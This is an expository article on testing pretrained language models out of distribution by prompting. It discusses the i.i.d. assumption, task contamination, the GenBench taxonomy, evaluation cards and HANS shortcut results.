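# Testing pretrained language models out of distribution without further training

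## What it means to test a pretrained model on unfamiliar data

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it by adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. Given a suitable passage to continue, called a prompt, the model can also translate a sentence or sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, even if nobody trained it for those tasks.

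Researchers use out-of-distribution evaluations to judge how well a pretrained model generalises, meaning how well what it acquired in training carries over to new cases. The evaluators leave the weights unchanged, put a task into the prompt, and score the answers on data that supposedly differ from the training data, though they seldom check this difference.

### Training sets, test sets and the distribution behind them

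Testing a model on its training examples proves little, since it could have memorised the answers. So a researcher with 10,000 labelled film reviews might train on 8,000 (the training set) and hold back 2,000 (the test set), usually chosen at random. Random selection makes it reasonable to treat every review in either set as an independent draw from the same probability distribution. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed".

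This assumption lets a score on a few thousand examples stand for performance in general. L(f(x), y) is the penalty when model f answers f(x) and the right label is y. Researchers want to know the true risk, R_true(f) = E[L(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over the whole distribution. They cannot compute it, so they compute the empirical risk, R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), which is the average over n actual examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard reasoning that if training and test data follow one distribution, the empirical risk converges to the true risk as the sample grows, so a model that does well in training should do about as well on new data. A held-out test set relies on the same convergence, with the advantage that the model was not fitted to those examples.

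Test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when their joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y differs from that of the training data, P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). This difference, called a distribution shift, can be in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and labels, or in both. Training on film reviews and testing on tweets would be an example. Tamang and colleagues write that a model trained in the usual way "will perform poorly" under such a shift, which is too strong. Good performance is no longer guaranteed, but the model might still do well on the tweets, and the purpose of the test is to find out whether it does.

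For decades, hardly anyone tested language models out of distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on generalisation in language processing, describes a field in which researchers mostly required only that training and test examples be different. Scores on random splits rose very fast. On GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Meanwhile, other studies found that models with excellent scores performed worse when the genre, topic or population of writers changed. Some of those models had relied on shortcuts that happened to work in a particular dataset. A random split cannot expose such shortcuts, because they work equally well on the training and test examples.

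### Pretraining, post-training and base models

The film-review classifier has a single training set, whereas a current language model is trained on a series of them. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate reasoning, divides this series into two broad stages.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer trains the model to predict the next token across a broad corpus of web pages, textbooks, academic papers and code. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. Some developers finish with a smaller amount of higher-quality text, often mathematics or code. This step is called midtraining, and Chan and colleagues count it as part of pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

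Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions. Instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning uses instructions with two responses, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning often follows, rewarding answers that pass some check, such as having the correct result in mathematics. The chat assistants that most people use have gone through all these stages. A base model, which has had no post-training, may continue a question with an answer or equally with a second question, as on an exam sheet.

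### Prompting instead of training

Until about 2020, the usual way to get a pretrained model to do a task was fine-tuning, which meant training it further on labelled examples of that one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how, in 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 had already shown that a single model could attempt many tasks without any update to its weights. Its results were weak, however, and it scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

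Its successor GPT-3 made prompting a standard way to evaluate. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a model with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and ran it on more than two dozen datasets without touching the weights. They tested three conditions whose names have stuck:

- Zero-shot: the prompt holds an instruction and no examples.
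- One-shot: the prompt also holds one demonstration, a worked example with its answer.
- Few-shot: the prompt holds as many demonstrations as fit, which for GPT-3 meant roughly 10 to 100.

On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, GPT-3 reached 71.2% few-shot, compared with 60.5% for the best fine-tuned model that also answered without looking anything up, but it trailed fine-tuned models on many other datasets. One reason Brown and colleagues wanted to drop fine-tuning was that a large model trained on a narrow dataset can learn accidental patterns in it and then generalise badly outside it, so prompting was meant partly as a remedy for poor OOD performance.

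In-context learning is the general name for doing a task from the prompt with the model's weights unchanged. "Learning" may be too strong a word, and Brown and colleagues deliberately used the term without taking a position on whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one from its training. Usage has since shifted, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term for cases where the model appears to learn something new.

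Here is a zero-shot prompt for sentiment classification. The question at the top comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), and the reviews are made up.

```
Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?

Review: The plot sags, but the two leads are a joy to watch.
Sentiment:
```

And the same task few-shot, with two demonstrations:

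```
Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Funny, tender and beautifully shot.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The plot sags, but the two leads are a joy to watch.
Sentiment:
```

The evaluator then takes the answer from the model's probabilities for the next token. If "positive" gets 0.31 and "negative" gets 0.09, the evaluator records "positive" and ignores the remaining 0.60, which is spread over all other tokens. The evaluator compares this answer with the label a human gave the review, and repeats the process for the whole test set. Accuracy is the share of answers that match, and with two equally common labels, guessing would give about 50%. Wei and colleagues point out that if the favourable answers divide their probability among "positive", "good" and "great", the figure for "positive" comes out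 too low. To fix this, they listed the permitted answers in the prompt.

Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so comparing totals favors short answers. For most multiple-choice tasks, Brown and colleagues therefore compared the probability per token. On three datasets, they instead divided the answer's probability by the probability of the same words after a bare "Answer:", which cancels the advantage of common phrases. For free-form tasks, the model writes an answer and the evaluator compares it with a reference. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt.

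### Three ways to get a sentiment classifier

A researcher who wants to classify film reviews by sentiment can train a small model from scratch on labelled reviews, fine-tune a pretrained model on them, or prompt a pretrained model without further training. All three models can be tested on the same reviews, but their weights were learned from different data.

| Procedure | Data behind the weights before the test | Labelled reviews used | Where a shift could lie |
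|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Labelled reviews only | The full training set | Between those reviews and the test |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained model | A broad text corpus, any post-training data, then labelled reviews | Usually thousands or more | Between the reviews and the test, or between the earlier data and either of them |
| Prompting it unchanged | A broad text corpus and any post-training data | None, or a handful in the prompt | Between all of that data and the test |

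A researcher who trains a model from scratch has the training reviews and can compare them directly with the test reviews. The same comparison is possible with fine-tuning, though Hupkes and colleagues observe that researchers who fine-tuned typically went back to random splits, which don't test generalisation within the task. With prompting, the comparison is very hard or impossible, because the only training data are trillions of tokens of miscellaneous text, often private to the developer, plus whatever was used in post-training. GenBench, the project behind that review, classifies studies that test a pretrained model directly as "pretrain-test", and calls a shift between the pretraining and test data a pretrain–test shift. It uses the label "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation but never check how the distributions relate. Hupkes and colleagues found few studies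 of prompted models that did check.

Wei and colleagues report scores for both fine-tuning and prompting on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. T5-11B, a pretrained model with 11 billion parameters, reached 97.5% after fine-tuning. LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model from Google, scored 51.0% zero-shot, which is chance level, and 92.3% with five demonstrations. GPT-3 scored 71.6% zero-shot and 95.6% with eight demonstrations.

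Five examples can hardly have taught LaMDA-PT what a bad review looks like. More likely, the model already had the ability and the zero-shot prompt failed to elicit it. Wei and colleagues suggest that base models struggle with prompts unlike the format of their pretraining text. The habit of treating a large few-shot gain as a sign of distribution shift goes back to GPT-3, which scored 14.4% zero-shot and 41.5% few-shot on WebQuestions. Brown and colleagues took that gain as a hint that the questions, or the style of their answers, were out of distribution. By the same reasoning, film reviews would be out of distribution for LaMDA-PT, even though much of its pretraining data came from the web, where film reviews are common. A jump from zero-shot to few-shot is weak evidence of a shift in subject matter, because a mismatch of format would produce the same jump.

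For few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the task's training set when it had one. These demonstrations usually come from the same distribution as the test examples, so even if the test examples are unlike the pretraining data, the prompt contains a few similar ones.

### What "without further training" leaves out

Hupkes and colleagues describe the extreme form of in-context learning as evaluating a model on a range of tasks "without any further training". This is accurate in that the evaluator does no training, but it leaves open what the developer did beforehand.

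The rest of the SST-2 results show how much this can matter. Wei and colleagues instruction-tuned LaMDA-PT on dozens of datasets rephrased as instructions, leaving out every sentiment dataset for the sentiment test. They tested both models zero-shot, with no training during the test. The tuned model, FLAN, averaged 92.6%, against 51.0% for the base model. Some of the gain may not come from the tuning, since the base model got prompts designed for GPT-3.

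FLAN's developers deliberately held out the test task, but a developer who wants a useful product has no reason to do so. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports that the instruction data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open chat models built on Meta's LLaMA, contained examples of tasks that evaluators were using as zero-shot tests. It also reports that both models improved on LLaMA on tasks with more than one such example in the data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) likewise warns that a model's higher score may reflect more exposure to the test task rather than real superiority.

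Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), illustrates this well because its developers published the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining on 100 billion, then training on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending on model size. The result is Olmo 3 Base. Post-training then produces separate variants, including Olmo 3 Instruct for ordinary conversation. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) counts 2 million prompts with responses for supervised fine-tuning, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning in the Instruct data. An evaluator who downloads Olmo 3 Instruct and gives it the sentiment prompt does no further training, but is testing a model that Ai2 has already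 trained extensively beyond pretraining.

Strictly, then, only a base model fits the description of a model that has learned to predict text and nothing else, and even a base model may not fit it fully, because its training can include instruction data. About 5% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix is Flan, a collection that grew out of the FLAN work, and another 1.1% is instruction data from Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 post-training project. Ettinger and colleagues included this material deliberately, to prepare the model for post-training. When they compared two midtraining runs of equal length, the run with instruction data and worked reasoning averaged 50.7 on their base-model benchmarks, and the run without them averaged 48.8. The datasets that Wei and colleagues assembled for FLAN include SST-2, but Olmo 3 uses only a subset of Flan, so an evaluator would have to check the released data to find out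 whether a base-model test on SST-2 is free of sentiment training.

Chan and colleagues concede that the training data do not cleanly separate base models from post-trained ones, but they defend the distinction. They argue that pretraining text includes wrong answers and faulty reasoning that nobody tried to exclude, whereas developers curate post-training data for success. That seems right about what each stage optimises. It helps less with distribution shift, which depends on whether the training data included material like the test, whatever that data is called.

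Developers don't always release a model's base version. Qwen3 32B, a strong open-weight model, has no released base version. But more documented models are becoming available. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) both accompany models with open training data and checkpoints from successive stages, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, announces five small base models with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions and follows three of them through each stage of post-training. An evaluator can likewise run the sentiment prompt on the base checkpoint and each later one to see at which stage the score appears.

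## Stating which shift the test is supposed to contain

After choosing a checkpoint and a test set, an evaluator has to state how the test data differ from the data the checkpoint was trained on. The term "out of distribution" doesn't specify the difference. Tweets, for example, differ from film reviews in length, spelling, subject and slang, and sometimes in what counts as a complaint. A model may handle some of these differences and fail on others, so a score on tweets means little unless the evaluator states which difference the test is meant to cover.

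### Covariate, label and full shift

The usual way to pin the difference down is to split the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The first factor, p(x), is how likely each input is. The second, p(y | x), is how likely each label is for a given input, and it amounts to a description of the task. Hupkes and colleagues sort shifts by which factor changes:

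- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. A sentiment classifier learns from reviews of some products and then has to judge reviews of products launched later.
- Label shift: p(x) stays the same and p(y | x) changes. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software and praise for mascara.
- Full shift: both change. A translation system has to take on a language pair that it never handled in training.

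The term "label shift" is ambiguous, and writing out which factor changes avoids confusion. Hupkes and colleagues note that other researchers use "concept shift" for what they call label shift. Tamang and colleagues write "concept drift", and their example is a negative word that becomes praise in slang. Elsewhere in machine learning, "label shift" commonly means a change in p(y), the overall frequency of each label, as when half the training reviews are favourable but nine in ten test reviews are.

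Covariate shift makes the cleanest test because the right answer to each input stays the same. Under label shift, the same input has one label in training and another at test time, so it is unclear which answer counts as good generalisation. Full shift can avoid this problem, because a test input such as a sentence in a new language may not have had a label before.

For this reason, researchers usually try to remove a label shift before they test. They can train the model further on the new labels, or they can add a marker to the input, so that it reads "software: it doesn't run" or "mascara: it doesn't run". Each input then has one right answer again. Any remaining shift is a covariate shift, and there may be none if the training data contained both markers.

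A prompt also turns a change of task into a change of inputs. "Only a moron would enjoy this film" is labeled negative for sentiment but positive for toxicity detection. If x is only the sentence, switching tasks changes p(y | x). If x also includes a question, such as "Is the sentiment positive or negative?" or "Is this comment toxic?", each input has its own answer, so switching tasks changes only which inputs the model receives.

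A claim to have tested a prompted model on a "new task" is a claim about inputs, namely that text resembling the question and its answer was rare or missing in the training data. In principle, someone could check this by searching that data. GenBench makes much the same point in its FAQ about T5 and similar models, which handle new tasks without added parameters. There may still be a label shift, but showing this requires an explicit check, for example that questions in task form did not occur in the pretraining corpus.

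### The five axes of the GenBench taxonomy

The type of shift is one of five axes along which Hupkes and colleagues classify studies of generalisation.

| Axis | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the researchers run the test | Practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness |
| Generalisation type | What the model should carry over | Compositional, structural, across tasks, across languages, across domains, robustness |
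| Shift type | Which factor of the distribution changes | Covariate, label, full, multiple, assumed |
| Shift source | How the differing data came about | Naturally occurring, partitioned natural data, generated shift, fully generated |
| Shift locus | Between which stages the data differ | Train–test, finetune train–test, pretrain–train, pretrain–test, multiple |

A cognitive study compares models with people or uses models to learn about people, and an intrinsic study tests whether the model learned the intended task in the intended way. Compositional generalisation means recombining familiar parts into new wholes. Structural generalisation concerns grammatical form, and robustness means ignoring accidental patterns in the training data. In a generated shift, one side of the comparison is natural text and the researchers construct the other.

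The source axis comes with a small formalism that is handy for stating a shift. Hupkes and colleagues imagine a single base distribution behind all the data in an experiment, p(x, y, τ), where τ is the property that the test is about, such as the length of a sentence or the date of writing. A rule f then sorts examples by that property:

p(x_test, y_test) = p(x_base, y_base | f_test(τ) = true)

A second rule, f_pretrain, defines the pretraining data in the same way. For a test of generalisation over time, τ would be the date, f_pretrain might select all text written before 2025, and f_test all text written since. A full description of the shift includes τ and both rules. Someone who prompts a finished model chooses f_test, but the developer has already chosen f_pretrain, perhaps without writing it down.

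The pretrain–test locus covers studies that prompt an unchanged model and, more rarely, studies that fine-tune a model on examples from the same distribution as its pretraining data and then test it on data from a different one. Prompting studies and ordinary train–test studies both have only one training stage, but Hupkes and colleagues separate them because pretraining usually has a general-purpose objective, while ordinary training aims at one task.

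The boundary therefore depends on the evaluation task as well as the model. Under GenBench's FAQ, a study that measures how well Olmo 3 Base predicts the next token of news articles has a train–test locus, because the evaluation task is the pretraining task. Asking the same model whether each article is favourable to the government changes the locus to pretrain–test.

### When the shift is only assumed

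In GenBench, Hupkes and colleagues record a shift as assumed unless a study's researchers verified it empirically or earlier literature supports it. They describe the label as "hopefully" temporary.

A label other than "assumed" doesn't mean that anyone measured the shift. In the review's example, researchers commonly take a switch of domain to be a covariate shift, and that convention is enough to avoid the "assumed" label. A study that trains on film reviews and tests on tweets can therefore count as covariate even if nobody compared the two sets. Hupkes and colleagues also admit that a change of domain may change the labels of some examples, as in the mascara example, but they still record a covariate shift if the underlying task is the same.

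An experiment by Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, shows how the same test data can contain a known shift for one model and an assumed shift for another. They trained a small model (25 million parameters) on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. For the test, they chose a percentage of words, τ, and put a single typo into each of those words. In training, τ was essentially zero.

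They also put typos into the questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and tested Llama 3.1 8B on them. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. But Meta trained Llama on web text, where typos are common, so the drop shows that typos hurt Llama's accuracy without showing that they were outside its training distribution. Suresh and colleagues have some indirect evidence that they were, since typos activated extra features inside both models. However, confusing input might do that even if similar input was common in the training data.

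Hupkes and colleagues give several reasons why researchers don't check whether a shift is present. Sometimes general knowledge of language makes the shift plausible enough. For prompted models, the problem is more often the corpus.

The training corpus may not be public. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark, contains several tasks designed to measure generalisation, but the developers of the models tested on it had not published their training data, so the task writers could only guess what it contained.

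The training corpus may also be too big to inspect. In the call for its second workshop, GenBench (2024) described the training corpora of language models as "at best" hard to analyse. No one can read a few trillion tokens, and a search for exact phrases won't find the same task worded differently.

Sometimes researchers have the corpus but don't examine it closely. The review's examples are GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. OpenAI had all of GPT-3's training data and searched it for copies of test items, but Hupkes and colleagues found no extensive analysis of how the training and test data were related. Searching for copies of a test question doesn't show whether the corpus contains thousands of similar ones.

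The GPT-3 case suggests that publishing corpora won't be enough by itself, but publication does remove one excuse for leaving the shift unstated. GenBench (2024) tried to build on this in its shared task. It picked three public corpora (C4, RedPajama and Dolma) that participants could search with an existing tool, and three popular test sets: MMLU, the programming problems of HumanEval, and SiQA, which has questions about social situations. Participants had to devise a way to measure the shift between a corpus and a test set, then produce a version of the test, with at least 200 examples, in which the shift was larger. This reverses the usual order, in which researchers choose the test first and assume the shift.

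A conceptual problem would remain even with perfect access. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes how to evaluate generalisation in a model that already carries so much from pretraining as a "fundamental open problem". If a fine-tuned model does worse on new data, the drop may reflect how far those data are from everything the model has seen, including in pretraining, rather than how far they are from the fine-tuning set, which is the shift the researchers had in mind. Prompting involves no fine-tuning set, so the shift can only be defined relative to everything the model has seen.

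### How common assumed shifts are

To find out which kinds of study researchers were running, Hupkes and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an online library of papers on language processing, for titles and abstracts containing "generalise", "generalisation" or their American spellings. They discarded papers that used the word in another sense, tested only on random splits, or combined text with images or other media. One annotator labelled each remaining paper on all five axes, a second checked the labels, and a third settled disagreements the two couldn't resolve. The preprint covers 619 experiments from 449 papers, and the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments.

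Most of the studies covered by the preprint concerned covariate shift, usually between a training or fine-tuning set and its test set. More than 30% tested generalisation across domains. Almost half used naturally occurring shifts, 11% used fully generated data, and 3% were motivated mainly by fairness. The preprint charts assumed shifts but gives no percentage for them in the text. Hupkes and colleagues describe the number of assumed shifts as unexpectedly high and say their share rose over the preceding five years, which they call a move "in the wrong direction".

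Most assumed shifts were at the pretrain–test locus. Hupkes and colleagues take this to confirm that large general-purpose corpora cause them, since an evaluator who prompts a model has no fine-tuning data to compare with the test data instead. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't quite confirm it, because it can't distinguish researchers who had no access to the pretraining data from those who had access and didn't check. Evaluating pretrained models directly was still one of the rarest designs in the review, although its share was also growing.

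The counts are also incomplete, because a search for papers with "generalisation" in the title or abstract misses evaluations described in other terms. It can miss the evaluations that developers often publish in their own technical reports. The trend lines start in 2018 and end before chat assistants became common, so they are weak evidence of the share today.

### Whether everything, or nothing, is out of distribution

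One objection to stating the shift is that some shift is always present. Asked whether this is so, GenBench's FAQ begins, "There probably is," and explains that without covariate shift between pretraining data and a later task, random samples from the two would be indistinguishable. That never happens in practice, even when test items have leaked into the pretraining corpus, because they sit among a great deal of other text. GenBench still does not record a shift for every study, because a label that applied to all of them would no longer distinguish those with a deliberate difference.

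Some models learn by filling in blanks, so all their pretraining inputs contain a special mask token that never appears in later tasks. Strictly speaking, this is a covariate shift, but GenBench ignores it and considers only whether the sentences differ.

This seems the right choice for a classification scheme, but if differences between distributions are easy to find, the evaluator has to explain why this particular one should be hard for the model. The taxonomy doesn't help with this, since it records the kind of shift and not its size. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that estimating the actual difference between two natural distributions is usually impossible.

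The opposite objection is that web-scale training leaves almost nothing out of distribution. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that most practical uses of a model trained on enormous amounts of English may be close to i.i.d., in which case complex generalisation isn't needed. They decline to judge when this holds, but say that researchers who believe it holds for their own setup should say so and explain why.

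*OODBench* (2026), which concerns models that combine images and text, goes further by defining OOD relative to the individual model. Older tests used categories that were missing from a closed training set. *OODBench* argues that with open-world training data, nobody can define such categories properly or verify that they are missing. This definition is risky because, if examples count as OOD when the model handles them poorly, low scores on them are to be expected.

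*Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work on how models learn representations, endorses both objections, though they sound contradictory. It holds that pretraining data and later data always differ in distribution, but that a test sample is very unlikely to be missing from a very large pretraining set. Both can be true because two distributions can have the same support, the set of inputs with a probability above zero, but different proportions within it. Suppose film reviews make up 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and 100% of a test. The distributions then differ greatly, even if the test contains no unfamiliar kind of review. *Contextures* concludes that for models pretrained on such large datasets, studying shifts in these proportions is enough.

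That conclusion depends on two premises that don't fit prompting well. The first is that people rarely use a model on a completely new distribution without fine-tuning it, but prompting means using it without fine-tuning, whatever the data. The second is the claim about coverage, which depends on what counts as the same sample. Almost any topic has occurred before, but most paragraph-long texts have never occurred word for word. The level of resemblance that matters for the test is somewhere between these two, and we can't determine it from the size of the corpus.

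Text written after a model's training data is the clearest counterexample to the claim that nothing is out of distribution. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares successive years of text in three corpora built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and the kind of source that is supposed to cover everything. Over time, documents grew longer, and their mix of topics, grammar and average meaning, as captured by numerical representations, moved further from where they had started. Models generalised steadily worse as the time gap between training and test data widened, and performance dropped more when they were trained on earlier text and tested on later text than the other way round.

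How much the second objection matters depends on why someone runs the test. A company that wants to sort customer complaints doesn't need to care whether they resemble the web text the model was trained on. The objection is serious for a researcher who wants to show that the model goes beyond its training, because a high score on familiar material can't show that. Anna Rogers made this point in a keynote at the first GenBench workshop (2023). She argued that if "emergent properties" of language models mean generalisation beyond the training data, researchers had not established that there were any and lacked the methodology to do so. Her criticism was about the evidence available in 2023, not about what the models could do.

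### An evaluation card for a prompting study

Hupkes and colleagues propose that authors state all this on an evaluation card, a small table with one entry per axis for each experiment. GenBench's website generates cards from a form, and the 2024 shared task required one. *Amuro and Char* (2024), a study of how pretraining and fine-tuning are related, has a card in its appendix.

In a hypothetical study, a wind-farm operator wants to know whether a base model can tell which of its technicians' maintenance notes report a fault. The model's weights are public, but its training data are not. The evaluator gives the model 500 notes, one at a time, in a zero-shot prompt and compares the answers with labels from the operator's engineers. The notes have never left the company, so the evaluator describes them as out of distribution.

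| Axis | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Practical | The operator wants to decide whether to use the model |
| Generalisation type | Across domains | The notes are terse and full of part numbers, unlike most web text |
| Shift type | Assumed | Nobody has compared the notes with the training data |
| Shift source | Naturally occurring | Both the notes and the training corpus existed before the study |
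| Shift locus | Pretrain–test | The weights stay as pretraining left them |

Researchers commonly treat a new domain as a covariate shift, which assumes a known domain to move away from. A web corpus is a mixture of thousands of domains, so this convention doesn't justify entering "covariate" for the shift type, even though the task seems fixed. The model is unlikely to have seen these 500 notes, because they are private, but it may still have read repair manuals, engineers' forums and the published logs of other operators.

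To justify the "covariate" entry, the evaluator could run the same prompt on a model with open training data, such as Olmo 3 Base, search that data for maintenance notes, and report how many turned up and how closely they resembled the test. If such notes are common, the evaluator should describe the study as a test of a useful skill on fairly familiar material, which may be all the operator needs.

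The card has no entry for some things that matter for prompting. If the evaluator added ten labelled notes to the prompt as demonstrations, every entry would stay the same, because demonstrations don't change the weights and don't count as training data in the formalism. The card also has no separate entry for post-training. The taxonomy has three stages (pretraining, training and testing), but Hupkes and colleagues note that some studies have more and say the scheme can be extended to cover them. An evaluator who swapped the base model for its chat version would have to add a line for the post-training data and enter "assumed" there as well, unless the developer had published the data.

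## What a general-purpose training objective changes in the meaning of a score

An evaluation card records where a shift lies but not how to interpret the score. The interpretation is fairly settled for a model trained on one task. Its developers wanted it to learn that task, and a drop on new data shows how well that learning generalizes. Pretraining has a different aim, so a pretrained model's low score can have causes that don't arise with a task-specific model.

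### Two losses side by side

A loss is the average penalty that training lowers. If a model's only job is to label reviews, the usual loss is

L_task(θ) = E[−log p_θ(y | x)], with (x, y) drawn from P_task

where θ stands for the weights, x for a review and y for its label. Pretraining uses

L_text(θ) = E[−Σₜ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)], with (w₁, w₂, …) drawn from P_text

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of a document.

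The formulas are nearly the same. Both penalise a model for giving a low probability to what actually came next, but they average over different distributions. P_task contains one task, while P_text contains whatever people wrote, with tasks scattered through it.

L_task is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each label is right for a given review, whereas L_text is lowest when they match how often each token follows a given passage in the corpus. A perfect text predictor therefore gives a wrong answer to a riddle if most web pages that pose the riddle follow it with a wrong answer.

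A low L_text also guarantees very little about performance on any single task. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sentiment question. Guessing between two labels gives an average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per answer, and perfect answers give zero, so mastering the task would lower the average loss by about 0.0000007 per token. A model could therefore be extremely close to the best possible loss and still classify sentiment at chance. GPT-3 and its successors learned many tasks from text, but people found this out by testing them.

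A pretrained model has no training set for the task, so it has no natural in-distribution score. For a classifier trained on film reviews, that score is its accuracy on held-out film reviews, and an evaluator can subtract its accuracy on tweets to measure the drop. The equivalent for a pretrained model is its loss on held-out web text, which isn't comparable with an accuracy. The evaluator can prompt the model with film reviews and then with tweets, but neither set represents its training distribution. If the model scores eight points lower on the tweets, they may be further from its training data or just harder.

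A classifier's task is built into its weights, while a prompted model has to infer its task from the prompt. A wrong answer from a prompted model may therefore mean that it misread the task, lacks the skill, or answered in a form the evaluator didn't count.

### What a failure on HANS means

HANS is a good test case because researchers have run it on both kinds of model. It tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The standard training set, MNLI, labels each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

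McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were using shortcuts, such as answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one when it is "The actor was paid by the judge". They counted 2,158 examples in the MNLI training set that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise only, so a model could learn them as a separate pattern and keep the shortcut.

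HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates, all of which invite the word-overlap shortcut or one of two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the right answer for half the pairs. The vocabulary is simple, and where a construction depends on a particular verb, that verb appears in the construction at least 50 times in MNLI. Four models trained on MNLI, including a fine-tuned version of Google's pretrained model BERT, all scored well on MNLI itself. On HANS, they were almost always right when the answer was entailment, but mostly scored below 10% when it wasn't, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

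Most other explanations for the fine-tuned BERT's failure on HANS are ruled out. Training fixed the task, the classifier can only return the three labels (with neutral and contradiction both counted as non-entailment), and the high MNLI score shows that the model does well on familiar data. The remaining explanation is that it learned the wrong rule. Hupkes and colleagues say that researchers in such studies take a failure as proof that the model didn't learn the task as intended. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) still interprets HANS results this way for a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on MNLI.

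Even this failure is better evidence about one round of training on MNLI than about BERT. McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to MNLI, and they point to evidence that the same BERT handles subject–verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) repeated the fine-tuning many times. The models scored about the same on MNLI, but their accuracy on the subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%.

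A prompted model is harder to diagnose. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports HANS results for MT-NLG, a base model with 530 billion parameters from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The permitted answers were "True" and "False". With no demonstrations, the model gave these two words a combined probability of only 70% on average, and it gave one of them much more than the other whatever the question. With two demonstrations, the combined probability rose to 100%, and accuracy was 70.2%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the demonstrations were all entailments, and to 78.6% with more demonstrations and a shifted threshold between the two answers.

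The weights were the same throughout, so the 8.4 points between 70.2% and 78.6% can't reflect a missing skill. The rise to 73% is odd, because demonstrations of entailment push the model towards the answer that the shortcuts produce. Apparently, some of the errors at 70.2% came from predicting "non-entailment" too often, which is the opposite of what McCoy and colleagues found in fine-tuned models. MT-NLG did use the shortcuts by default, according to its developers, but nobody could have worked out from the 70.2% how much they contributed.

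Two studies suggest that fine-tuning introduces much of the shortcut. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) tested BERT on HANS with prompts before any task-specific training. BERT classified 57.5% of the entailment pairs and 53.1% of the non-entailment pairs correctly. After fine-tuning in the study's K = 32 few-shot condition, those figures were 98.3% and 3.3%, while accuracy on MNLI rose only from 42.0% to 46.9%. *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021) found the same pattern, with HANS accuracy falling from about 62% zero-shot to below 55% after fine-tuning on 512 examples. But the models were close to chance before fine-tuning, so they may have shown no shortcut because they followed no rule at all.

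Recent models do much better, but their scores are still hard to interpret. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and got 86.3% on MNLI and 76.2% on HANS zero-shot. The gap is ten points, but guessing gives about 33% on MNLI's three labels and 50% on HANS. As a share of the distance from guessing to perfect, the scores are 79% and 52%, a gap of 27 points. Neither gap measures a drop out of distribution, because MNLI isn't the model's training distribution in the way it was for the fine-tuned BERT.

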